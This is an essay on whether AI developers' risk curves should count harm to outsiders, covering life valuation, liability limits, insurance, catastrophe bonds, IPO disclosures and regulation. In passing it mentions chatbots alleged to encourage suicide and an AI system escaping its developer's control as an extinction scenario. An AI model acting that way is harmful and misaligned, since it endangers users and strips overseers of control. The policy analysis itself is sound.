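Outrage at pricing lives depends partly on politics and presentation, which weakens it as evidence that the practice is wrong. Libertarian students felt little outrage, while socialists felt it even about ordinary purchases. Outrage also changes with how a choice is presented, even when the number of deaths stays the same. But calm acceptance changes with presentation too, so the effect of presentation isn't a reason to trust people only when they aren't angry.

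Putting a price on life can also protect people. In the early 1980s, American officials disagreed over a rule requiring employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals. The workplace safety agency had valued the deaths the rule would prevent at medical costs and lost earnings, and the rule's costs appeared to exceed its benefits. Viscusi recalculated the benefits using the value of a statistical life (VSL) and found they were about ten times as large. The government issued the rule the day after his report reached the White House. A philosopher called another of Viscusi's papers on the value of life the most immoral he had ever read.

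The jurors who said that GM valued life too lightly were right. GM and Ford both priced lives far below what people would pay for their own safety, which made worthwhile precautions look wasteful. Outrage at a price is therefore a good reason to check whether it is too low and who keeps the money saved. If the price passes both checks, anyone who still objects needs an argument about rights or consent, not only anger.

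## How much of the harm to others reaches the company's own losses?

When the hospitals' computers fail in the developer's example, people outside the company lose $2.43 billion, counting the thirty deaths at the American price. The developer pays them $150 million. The company curve counts only that payment and the developer's own costs, so it leaves out the other $2.28 billion of harm.

| Scenario | Harm to others | Compensation paid | Share of that harm | Company's total loss as a share of society's |
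|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | $100 million | $20 million | 20% | 38% |
| Hospital shutdown | $2.43 billion | $150 million | 6% | 8% |
| Mass-casualty misuse | $1.92 trillion | $15 billion | 0.8% | 1% |
| Human extinction | about $114,000 trillion | none | 0% | less than a millionth |

The last column is higher than the one before it because the company's total loss includes its own costs. The company curve averages $34 million a year, of which $22 million is compensation. The societal curve averages about $2.0 billion even without extinction, so the company bears less than 2% of the average loss.

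Actual compensation also varies widely. Target's data breach settlement was 6% of the lower estimate of victims' losses, while Equifax's could reach more than twice the lower estimate for its breach.

### Outsiders in the FAIR standard

The FAIR Institute's standard for cyber risk counts harm to outsiders only through the losses their reactions cause the company. Version 3.0 divides each loss into primary and secondary loss. Primary loss comes directly from the event, such as the cost of investigating it. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of customers, investors, employees, regulators, business partners and the community. The analyst estimates what percentage of events will provoke such reactions and how much those reactions will cost the company.

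FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis* explains that the model is used to answer "How much money might we lose" each time an event occurs. Fines and court judgments are mostly secondary losses because outsiders impose them. If thieves steal an encrypted database without the key, outsiders will probably not react, so the secondary loss is likely to be zero. Salah's *Second Thoughts on Secondary Loss in FAIR* quotes a related industry document that describes outsiders as "secondary threats" once they begin acting against the company's assets. A widow who sues over her husband's death in the hospital shutdown would be a secondary threat.

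Suppose 60% of hospital shutdowns lead to successful claims, which cost the company $250 million each time. Compensation still averages $150 million per shutdown, but the company now has a 1.2% yearly chance of losing $300 million and a 0.8% chance of losing $50 million. If its lawyers halved the share of shutdowns that lead to successful claims, the company's loss curve would improve, but the same thirty people would still die. A death that leads to no lawsuit, fine or lost sale adds nothing to the curve.

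This is a sensible way to work out how much cash a company needs. Analysts who also want to count the deaths have to choose the standard's non-financial measures.

### Why most harm never becomes a bill

Victims usually have to show that the company more likely than not caused their loss. Suppose 270 of the hospitals' patients would have died that week anyway, and the shutdown raises the number to 300. Each family can show only a 10% chance that the shutdown killed their relative, so all 300 claims could fail even if everyone agreed that the shutdown caused 30 of the deaths. The developer could also argue that a criminal did the damage and would have done it with another company's model. Courts have little experience with such questions. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI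 Risk Tradeable* (2026) counts these suits among the earliest tests of liability for harm from AI.

Some harms never lead to a claim against the company. If 50 million people each lose $10, the total is $500 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over $10 unless a lawyer can combine the claims. People not yet born can't sue, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

The law may also award less than the victim lost. England's fixed payment for bereavement is a tiny fraction of any official price per death. Some laws cap what a company must pay for an accident, and many contracts cap what it owes its customers.

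These filters multiply. If victims could prove that the developer's system caused half of the $2.43 billion, sued for half of that amount, and courts awarded them a quarter of what they sued for, the developer would pay about $152 million.

Harm to others becomes a loss for the company much more easily when the claimants are organised and the evidence is clear. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, and its insurance didn't cover the whole sum (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The settlement is ten times what the developer pays for the hospital shutdown. How much a company loses from harming others depends heavily on who can sue, so it is a poor guide to how bad the harm was.

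### When the company can't pay

Even if a law removed all these filters and a court ordered a company to pay for all the harm it caused, the court couldn't collect more than the company has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that companies take too little care when they could cause more harm than they can pay for.

Even if the developer were liable for every dollar of harm from mass-casualty misuse, its loss would stop at $20 billion, when its assets ran out. A safeguard that eliminated the scenario would save society an average of $1.925 billion a year but save the company only $20 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore pay at most $20 million a year for it. It would also gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced deaths from a million to 100,000, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

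Shavell's argument also explains why such a company may not want insurance. Insuring the whole $1.92 trillion of harm to others would cost at least $1.9 billion a year. Most of that premium would pay for harm that the developer could otherwise leave the victims to bear.

The problem is milder if the company is liable only when it has been careless. Suppose a precaution costs $15 million a year and halves the probability of the mass-casualty event. If the company must pay compensation whether or not it was careful, the precaution saves it only $10 million a year. If it owes no compensation when it has been careful, taking the precaution leaves it with only its own costs of $5 billion when the event happens. The precaution then saves the company $17.5 million a year, which is more than it costs. However, courts would have to know what proper care looks like, and for a new kind of AI system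 they may not.

Real developers can be much richer than the one in the example. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which would cover about 7% of the harm to others in the mass-casualty scenario if all of it went to the victims. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so its suppliers might have claims on the same money. Shareholders could also lose the company's market value, which gives them a further reason to be careful, but that loss wouldn't compensate the victims.

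### Compensation moves a loss

The societal curve leaves out the $150 million the developer pays the hospital victims, because the payment moves money from the developer to the victims without changing society's total loss. That loss is still $2.48 billion, the sum of $2.43 billion in harm to others and $50 million in the developer's own costs.

Adding the company's total loss of $200 million to the harm to others would give $2.63 billion, but this counts the compensation twice. The error is 6% for the hospital shutdown and under 1% for the mass-casualty event, but for the data breach it raises the loss from $130 million to $150 million.

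Insurance payouts, fines and punitive damages also transfer money without adding to the overall loss. So do many lost sales, since customers who leave one developer often go to another. But legal fees for disputes over compensation belong on both curves, because they pay for work that people could have put to other uses.

The societal curve excludes compensation, but compensation still determines who bears the loss, and the prospect of paying it can make a company more careful. If the company takes more care, the benefit appears on the societal curve as a lower probability of harm.

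### AI liability insurance in 2026

With insurance, victims can receive more money than the company has. If the developer held $10 billion of cover for mass-casualty misuse, its victims would receive $25 billion instead of $15 billion, and the developer would still lose everything. If the policy excluded such misuse, victims would not receive the extra $10 billion. For smaller losses, an exclusion raises the company curve, because the developer has to pay claims that its insurer would have covered.

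Insurers moved away from covering AI during 2026. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude it. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) covered a think-tank's report which found that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, leaving room for disputes over claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies for professional errors, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a proper market for AI insurance.

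Much of this concerns businesses that use AI. It can still affect developers, because a hospital whose insurer refuses to pay has more reason to sue the company that made the model.

Developers have more trouble insuring against catastrophes. According to AI Frontiers, the market can't currently insure extreme ones because insurers have no stable record of past losses from which to set a price, and because the harm could exceed any single insurer's capital. Anthropic has similarly warned investors in its filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

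### Proposals to make developers bear more

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes punitive damages to account for the risk of harm that nobody could insure or pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that a court should add them when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, even if the developer meant no harm. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still has money.

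In the mass-casualty scenario, $1.905 trillion of harm goes uncompensated, or about $1.9 billion a year on average. To recover this through punitive damages for hospital shutdowns, which are 20 times as likely, courts would have to award about $95 billion per shutdown, but the developer has only $20 billion. Taking everything it had left after each shutdown would recover about $400 million a year, roughly a fifth of what Weil's approach requires. That would still be a far stronger incentive than the present $3 million a year in compensation for shutdowns.

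Data breaches are common enough for the charge to be applied to them, at $9.5 billion each, but a breach may not indicate how carefully the developer guards against mass-casualty misuse. American courts would also resist such a large charge. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and a $95 billion award would be over 600 times compensation of $150 million.

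Another proposal is to make insurance compulsory. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. This works only if insurers can tell who is careful. If they can't, a developer with full cover may take less care than an uninsured one, because it no longer risks its own assets. If the law demanded more cover than anyone sells, it would amount to a ban on development.

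American nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and if the damages exceed that coverage, every reactor's operator contributes. The pool comes to about $16 billion, which caps the operators' liability. The developer alone would pay roughly that amount for mass-casualty misuse. If five AI developers each pledged $20 billion, their $100 billion pool would cover about 5% of the harm. Each would also have a reason to watch the others, though it would bear only a fifth of the cost of its own mistakes.

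AI Frontiers instead proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high yearly payment from the developer. If a defined disaster occurs, they lose some or all of the money, and the fund pays it out. The trigger could be a court judgment, which is slow, or a measurable event, which is faster but hard to define. Developers with better safety ratings would pay investors less.

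The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund each year and would demand 10% to 14% a year in return. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would hold $350 million to $500 million. That would cover at most about a fifth of the harm from the hospital shutdown and about 0.03% of the harm from mass-casualty misuse. Even a $5 billion fund, which the proposal describes as possible within years, would cover about 0.3% of the harm from misuse.

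The safety incentive is also small. On $100 million of cover, the difference between paying 10% and 14% is $4 million a year. Investors can't lose more than they put in, so the price of the bond reflects the chance of a disaster large enough to empty the fund, but not how far the losses might exceed the fund. The bonds could still help pay for moderate disasters and would give developers a reason to accept outside audits.

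### What investors learn about harm to the public

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's risk factors include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Anthropic's IPO filing repeatedly describes harm to the public as a risk to the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that a serious incident involving *any* company's AI could cause a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Safety measures can also appear as risks, because delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing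 Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, takes the same approach in its filing. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX says inquiries into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, could lead to lawsuits, liability and the loss of some markets. OpenAI filed confidentially, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), so the public could not see what the filing said about its risks.

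The law requires a prospectus to warn investors about risks to their own money. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its stated public purpose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, therefore wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with his own register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus never mentions workers losing their skills through reliance on AI. Such a worker has probably suffered a real loss but would struggle to identify anyone to sue.

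## Should an AI developer's curve count harm to third parties and to humanity?

A developer that counts only its own losses will buy very different safeguards from one that counts everyone's. The table shows the most it would be worth paying each year to remove each scenario, calculated as its probability times its loss, with deaths valued at the American price.

| Scenario | Counting company losses | Counting society's losses |
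|---|---|---|
| Data breach | $10 million | $26 million |
| Hospital shutdown | $4 million | $50 million |
| Mass-casualty misuse | $20 million | $1.9 billion |
| Human extinction | $200,000 | $1.1 trillion |

On the company curve, preventing extinction is worth a fiftieth as much as preventing data breaches, but on the societal curve it is worth far more than everything else combined. The developer could draw only the company curve, put everyone's losses on a single curve, draw both, or leave the societal curve to a public body.

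### Leaving outside harm to the law

The case for counting only company losses goes back to the economist Milton Friedman. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that an executive works for the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected to do so. Friedman also doubted that executives would know how much to spend, or what their company's "appropriate share" of a social cost is.

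A safeguard that removed the mass-casualty scenario would cost the AI developer $1 billion a year and save it only $20 million, so shareholders would lose $980 million a year. Whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on the dollar value placed on each death, and running an AI company doesn't qualify someone to choose that value. A legislature could choose it, then charge developers for the harm they are expected to do. The charge would be one of the company's own costs, so its directors could look after its money without neglecting other people.

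No legislature has done this, and liability law leaves most of the harm with the victims. Until that changes, Friedman's point about consent also counts against the developer. The people who would die in the mass-casualty scenario didn't elect its executives either, and skipping the safeguard puts them at risk just as buying it costs shareholders money. The company curve is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much danger the company may create.

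### What shareholders would choose

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that executives should serve shareholders but argue that shareholders care about more than money. People buy electric cars and fair-trade coffee at some cost to themselves. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage may well want a company they own to do the same.

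Friedman's followers can reply that the company should make the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good are separable, as with gifts to charity. But shareholders can't use dividends to undo the damage from an oil well or a mass-casualty attack. When a company can prevent harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it, maximising profit may not give shareholders what they want.

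In their model, a shareholder counts each dollar of harm to others as λ dollars, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The shareholder votes for the cleaner option if

λ > profit given up ÷ harm to others avoided

The $1 billion safeguard reduces profit by $980 million a year. It avoids an average of $1.905 billion a year in harm, after subtracting the compensation victims would have received. Shareholders would therefore vote for it if they counted a dollar of harm to a stranger as a loss of at least 51 cents to themselves. At the British price, the safeguard avoids only $800 million in harm, so shareholders would vote against it even if they counted that harm in full.

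A vote also answers Friedman's worry about executives who pursue their own causes with other people's money, as Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* points out. But the people in danger have no vote unless they own shares, so their safety depends on how generous the shareholders are. Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. In their model, someone who isn't asked to vote will hold a company's shares at full price, even if they would have voted against its harmful product.

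Even a company run entirely for its shareholders would need a societal curve if those shareholders cared about strangers at all, because they can't weigh harm to strangers without an estimate of it.

### The duty of care

American negligence law already requires people to consider harm to others. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand described carelessness with a formula. Someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution when

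B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the injury that would result. The loss L is what the accident does to the victims, whatever share of it they could later recover in court.

The hospital shutdown has a 2% chance of happening each year and would do $2.43 billion of harm to others, so P × L is $48.6 million a year. If a safeguard costing $30 million a year would prevent the shutdown, a developer that declined to buy it would be careless by Hand's test. But a developer looking only at its company curve would decline, because the shutdown costs the company an average of $4 million a year.

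Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and usually ask what a reasonable person would have done. DoCRA Council's *Duty of Care Risk Analysis Standard* (2021) tries to turn that legal idea into a procedure for companies. It requires an organisation to consider everyone its activities might harm, reduce the risk to a level at which nobody would need a remedy, and choose safeguards no more burdensome than the risks they prevent. DoCRA Council's *The DoCRA Standard* still lists the document as a draft awaiting final approval, so a company can't cite it as settled practice.

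The draft supports counting everyone's harm but not converting it all to money. It warns that harms often lose their meaning when analysts express them financially. A company can instead define levels such as "acceptable", "unacceptable" and "catastrophic" separately for each party. For the company, "unacceptable" might mean losing a year's profit, and for the public it might mean a certain number of people going without hospital care. The company then checks whether a safeguard would cause the company a worse level of harm than the one it removes for the public.

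This would work for the hospital shutdown, but the result depends on who decides which harms belong on the same level. If the developer put a $200 million loss to itself on the same level as 100 deaths, it would implicitly value each death at $2 million. It should publish the pairs of harms it treats as equal so that the people who could be harmed can object.

### An official price and legal protection

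Viscusi recommends that companies use the same value of a statistical life as government regulators. A company deciding whether to add a safety feature and an agency deciding whether to require it are both weighing its cost against the lives it would save, so they should value those lives equally. Using the official value also prevents a company from choosing one that suits it.

The official price may be too low for some harms. In one of Viscusi's examples, a car buyer with a VSL of $9.1 million would decline to pay $100 for a feature that cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, because the reduction is worth only $91 to them. If a defect in a car they already owned raised their risk by the same amount, they might want much more than $91 in compensation, since they would be losing safety they had counted on. Viscusi therefore suggests that the VSL could be a floor for penalties over defects.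 Strangers whom an AI system endangers are in a similar position to the owner of the defective car, because they were safer before and never chose the product.

Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour because juries may punish a company for having priced lives at all. To qualify, an analysis would have to follow the procedures for federal regulations and use the Department of Transportation's VSL. If the analysis showed that a safety feature wasn't worth its cost, the company could use it in its defence, but victims' lawyers couldn't introduce it on their own. The analysis would have no protection if the company skipped a feature that it showed was worth the cost. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the department for approval, and following an approved one could be a defence against negligence claims.

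At the official price, the $1 billion safeguard has a benefit of $1.9 billion a year, so the developer would lose its legal protection if it declined the safeguard. But the developer would still choose the probability of mass-casualty misuse. If it used 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the benefit would fall to $963 million, the safeguard would fail the test, and the developer could decline it and keep its protection. Car makers' estimates can be checked against records of millions of accidents, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, so a safe harbour for AI would need outsiders to check the probabilities.

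California has adopted a much weaker form of protection. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a law called SB 813 creates government-approved auditors for AI companies and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit. Developers are not required to get an audit.

### Drawing both curves

Putting everything on one curve satisfies the duty of care but makes the curve useless to a finance department. The mass-casualty event appears at $1.925 trillion, while the company can lose only $20 billion. A treasurer reading the societal curve couldn't tell how likely the company was to run out of money or how much insurance to buy.

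A developer with two curves can use the company curve to plan cash, reserves and insurance, and the societal curve to make decisions about safeguards and releases. Legislators can use the gap between the curves to see how much of the harm current rules leave others to bear.

The developer might publish the societal curve but set its budget using the company curve. For example, the company curve would support rejecting a $30 million safeguard against the hospital shutdown, even though the societal curve would support buying it. Because the societal curve may otherwise be little more than publicity, the developer should say in advance which curve governs which decisions, and explain its reasons whenever it rejects a safeguard that the societal curve supports.

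### Who should draw the societal curve

A developer that estimates how much harm it may do to others has a conflict of interest. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn that limits on risk may encourage companies to produce low estimates "with an added veneer of plausibility". They conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, but that companies should decide if regulators don't.

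One of their remedies is to split an estimate among several people. For a biological attack, a different assessor would estimate how much AI helps with each of five steps: having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Nobody could then easily steer the total. This helps against a single biased assessor, but small biases in the same direction still multiply. If the company employed all five assessors and each lowered their probability by 20%, the combined estimate would fall to about a third of its proper value.

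A regulator couldn't easily draw the curve alone either. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

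Public bodies also leave out harms when it suits them. The EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air but kept counting industry's costs, and a government that wants to win an AI race could do something similar. This risk is a reason to publish the inputs so that others can redraw the curve, but it doesn't make the developer more neutral.

Ideally, the developer should draw both curves, and a public body should set the inputs on which the developer has the strongest conflict of interest: the price per death, whose deaths count, and what the developer's risk is compared with. Outside experts should check the probabilities. If no public body sets these inputs, the developer should still draw the societal curve, using official prices it didn't choose.

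### What current rules ask developers to count

Several rules already require or encourage developers to consider harm to outsiders, but none of them requires a societal curve in money.

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to companies that develop the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise the results when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law's thresholds for deaths and damage determine which risks count, but developers don't have to estimate a total loss.

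In addition to the thresholds, the definition requires the incident to involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If criminals directed the attack on the hospitals and used the model only as a tool, the shutdown wouldn't count, whatever it cost. The mass-casualty scenario would count if the misuse involved a biological weapon. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a standard that applies to everyone.

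New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go further. In September 2026 its governor ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent checks, and in November he announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

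The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a loss curve. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, companies that sign it estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, compare the results with criteria they set beforehand, and then decide whether to proceed. The estimates may be numbers or descriptions, so a company can comply without putting a monetary value on any harm.

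EU law on sustainability reporting requires large companies to report both how social and environmental issues affect their finances and how they affect people and the environment. This resembles the two-curve answer, except that money figures are used mainly for the effects on the company's finances. Companies judge their impact on others by how serious, widespread and hard to repair it is. In 2025 and 2026 the EU narrowed the law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover.

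The voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, lists harms to people, organisations and ecosystems, and covers both monetary and non-monetary costs. Koessler and colleagues observe that it recommends setting "risk tolerances" but gives little guidance on how to do so.

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to weigh other people's interests as well as its shareholders', but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the victims of a hospital shutdown could not.

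| Rule | Harm to outsiders | Money figure for that harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks of listed kinds | Only a $1 billion threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks | Not required |
| EU sustainability reporting | Effects on people and the environment | Generally not required |
| NIST framework | People, organisations and ecosystems | Not required |
| Public benefit corporation | Everyone materially affected | Not required |

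### Whether benefits to outsiders count too

A developer might object that if it has to count harm to strangers, it should also count the benefits its products bring them. That is fair when it is deciding whether to release a system, but it would be a mistake to subtract those benefits from the losses on the curve.

Suppose the developer's products bring the public $5 billion of benefits a year beyond what customers pay. Subtracting that from each year's losses would turn both the data breach and the hospital shutdown into net gains. The probability of losing $1 billion or more would fall from 2.1% to 0.1%, although thirty patients would still die. The curve would no longer show how often serious harm occurs, and victims who received none of the benefits would seem to have lost nothing.

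Koessler and colleagues likewise keep benefits out of the measure of risk and consider them when setting the limit. Maritime regulators have done this with a ratio borrowed from aviation, which gives the benefit needed to justify the risk of one death. They measured aviation's benefits by company revenue. Revenue would undercount AI's benefits if AI produced scientific discoveries that nobody paid for, and overcount them if much of it came from customers who would otherwise have bought a rival's product.

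Lost benefits also matter when choosing safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions may also block legitimate researchers. If it costs $100 million to run and deprives them of $300 million in benefits, its burden in Hand's formula is $400 million.

### What rivals would have done anyway

Developers often say that a dangerous capability would exist even without them. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety framework takes account of "marginal risk", the risk a system adds given what others do. Some comparison of this kind is unavoidable, because cybercrime existed before AI and a developer shouldn't count all of it as its own.

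Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in harm in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that comparing a system with competitors' systems could let each company behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

Suppose five developers sell equally capable systems that together add a 0.1% yearly chance of mass-casualty misuse. If one developer withdrew, attackers would switch to another system, and the chance would stay at 0.1%. Each developer could truthfully say that its system adds no risk beyond what its rivals' systems already create. All five curves would then omit the scenario and its average loss of $1.9 billion a year.

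The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither fire passes that test, but American courts have still held someone responsible for one of the fires liable. SB 53 handles one part of the same problem for AI well. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot.

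The developer should likewise estimate its whole societal curve by asking how much risk its system would add if no other advanced AI system were available. This gives the developer credit for its safeguards, because they limit what attackers could do with its system alone. Comparing the system with its rivals is still the right way to predict what would happen if a single developer stopped, and the developer can report that result separately.

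A developer should measure benefits against the same baseline it uses for harms. If rivals would supply $4.5 billion of the $5 billion in public benefits anyway, the developer adds only $500 million. A developer that counts all the benefits of its release but only the harm it adds will make almost any release look worthwhile.

### One catastrophe, several developers

Comparing each system with a world without advanced AI avoids missing harm but counts the same harm more than once. Each of the five developers' curves would include a 0.1% chance of the same kind of attack, so adding the curves would give about 0.5%, five times the real figure. A regulator therefore needs a separate curve for the whole industry that counts each catastrophe once.

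The regulator might also want to divide the industry's risk among the developers, for instance to share the cost of a compensation fund. Each developer's curve could show a fifth of the loss at the full probability, which is $385 billion at 0.1%, or the full loss at a fifth of the probability, which is $1.925 trillion at 0.02%. Both average $385 million a year, but only the second shows the full size of the catastrophe. Under the first, none of the five curves would reach $1 trillion, so a rule against losses that large would never apply.

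The limits have to shrink along with the shares. American regulators once limited each of three hazards from a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, as Koessler and colleagues describe. Similarly, a limit of 0.1% for the industry would allow each of five equal developers only 0.02%. If every developer were allowed the full 0.1%, each could meet its limit while the industry as a whole became far too dangerous.

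Some risks don't overlap in this way. An attacker who can't use one system may use another, but a system that escapes its developer's control adds to the total danger whatever rivals do. If each of five developers had an independent 0.001% yearly chance of causing extinction through such an escape, the industry's yearly chance would be about 0.005%, and no developer could attribute any of its own 0.001% to its rivals.

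### When extinction outweighs everything else

Because extinction makes up nearly all of the developer's average societal loss, Hand's formula gives almost no guidance on ordinary safeguards. At the American price, a precaution that costs $1 billion a year would pass the test if it lowered the chance of extinction by a thousandth, from 0.001% to 0.000999%. Nobody could measure such a change, so supporters and opponents of the precaution could each assume whatever effect suited their position.

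The company curve has the opposite fault, since it makes removing the risk of extinction worth only $200,000 a year. Drawing both curves doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would still have to choose between a figure that justifies nearly any spending and one that justifies almost none.

The probability of extinction is also the easiest number to adjust. A developer that revised its estimate from 0.001% to 0.0001% would remove about $1 trillion from its average yearly loss, and nobody could use past events to prove the new estimate wrong. The case for leaving the judgement to a public body is therefore strongest for extinction. The regulator should set an industry-wide limit on the probability and require outside experts to estimate whether developers meet it. Developers can then compare ordinary safeguards using the average loss without extinction, and add a benefit for preventing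 extinction only where they can explain how a safeguard would prevent it.
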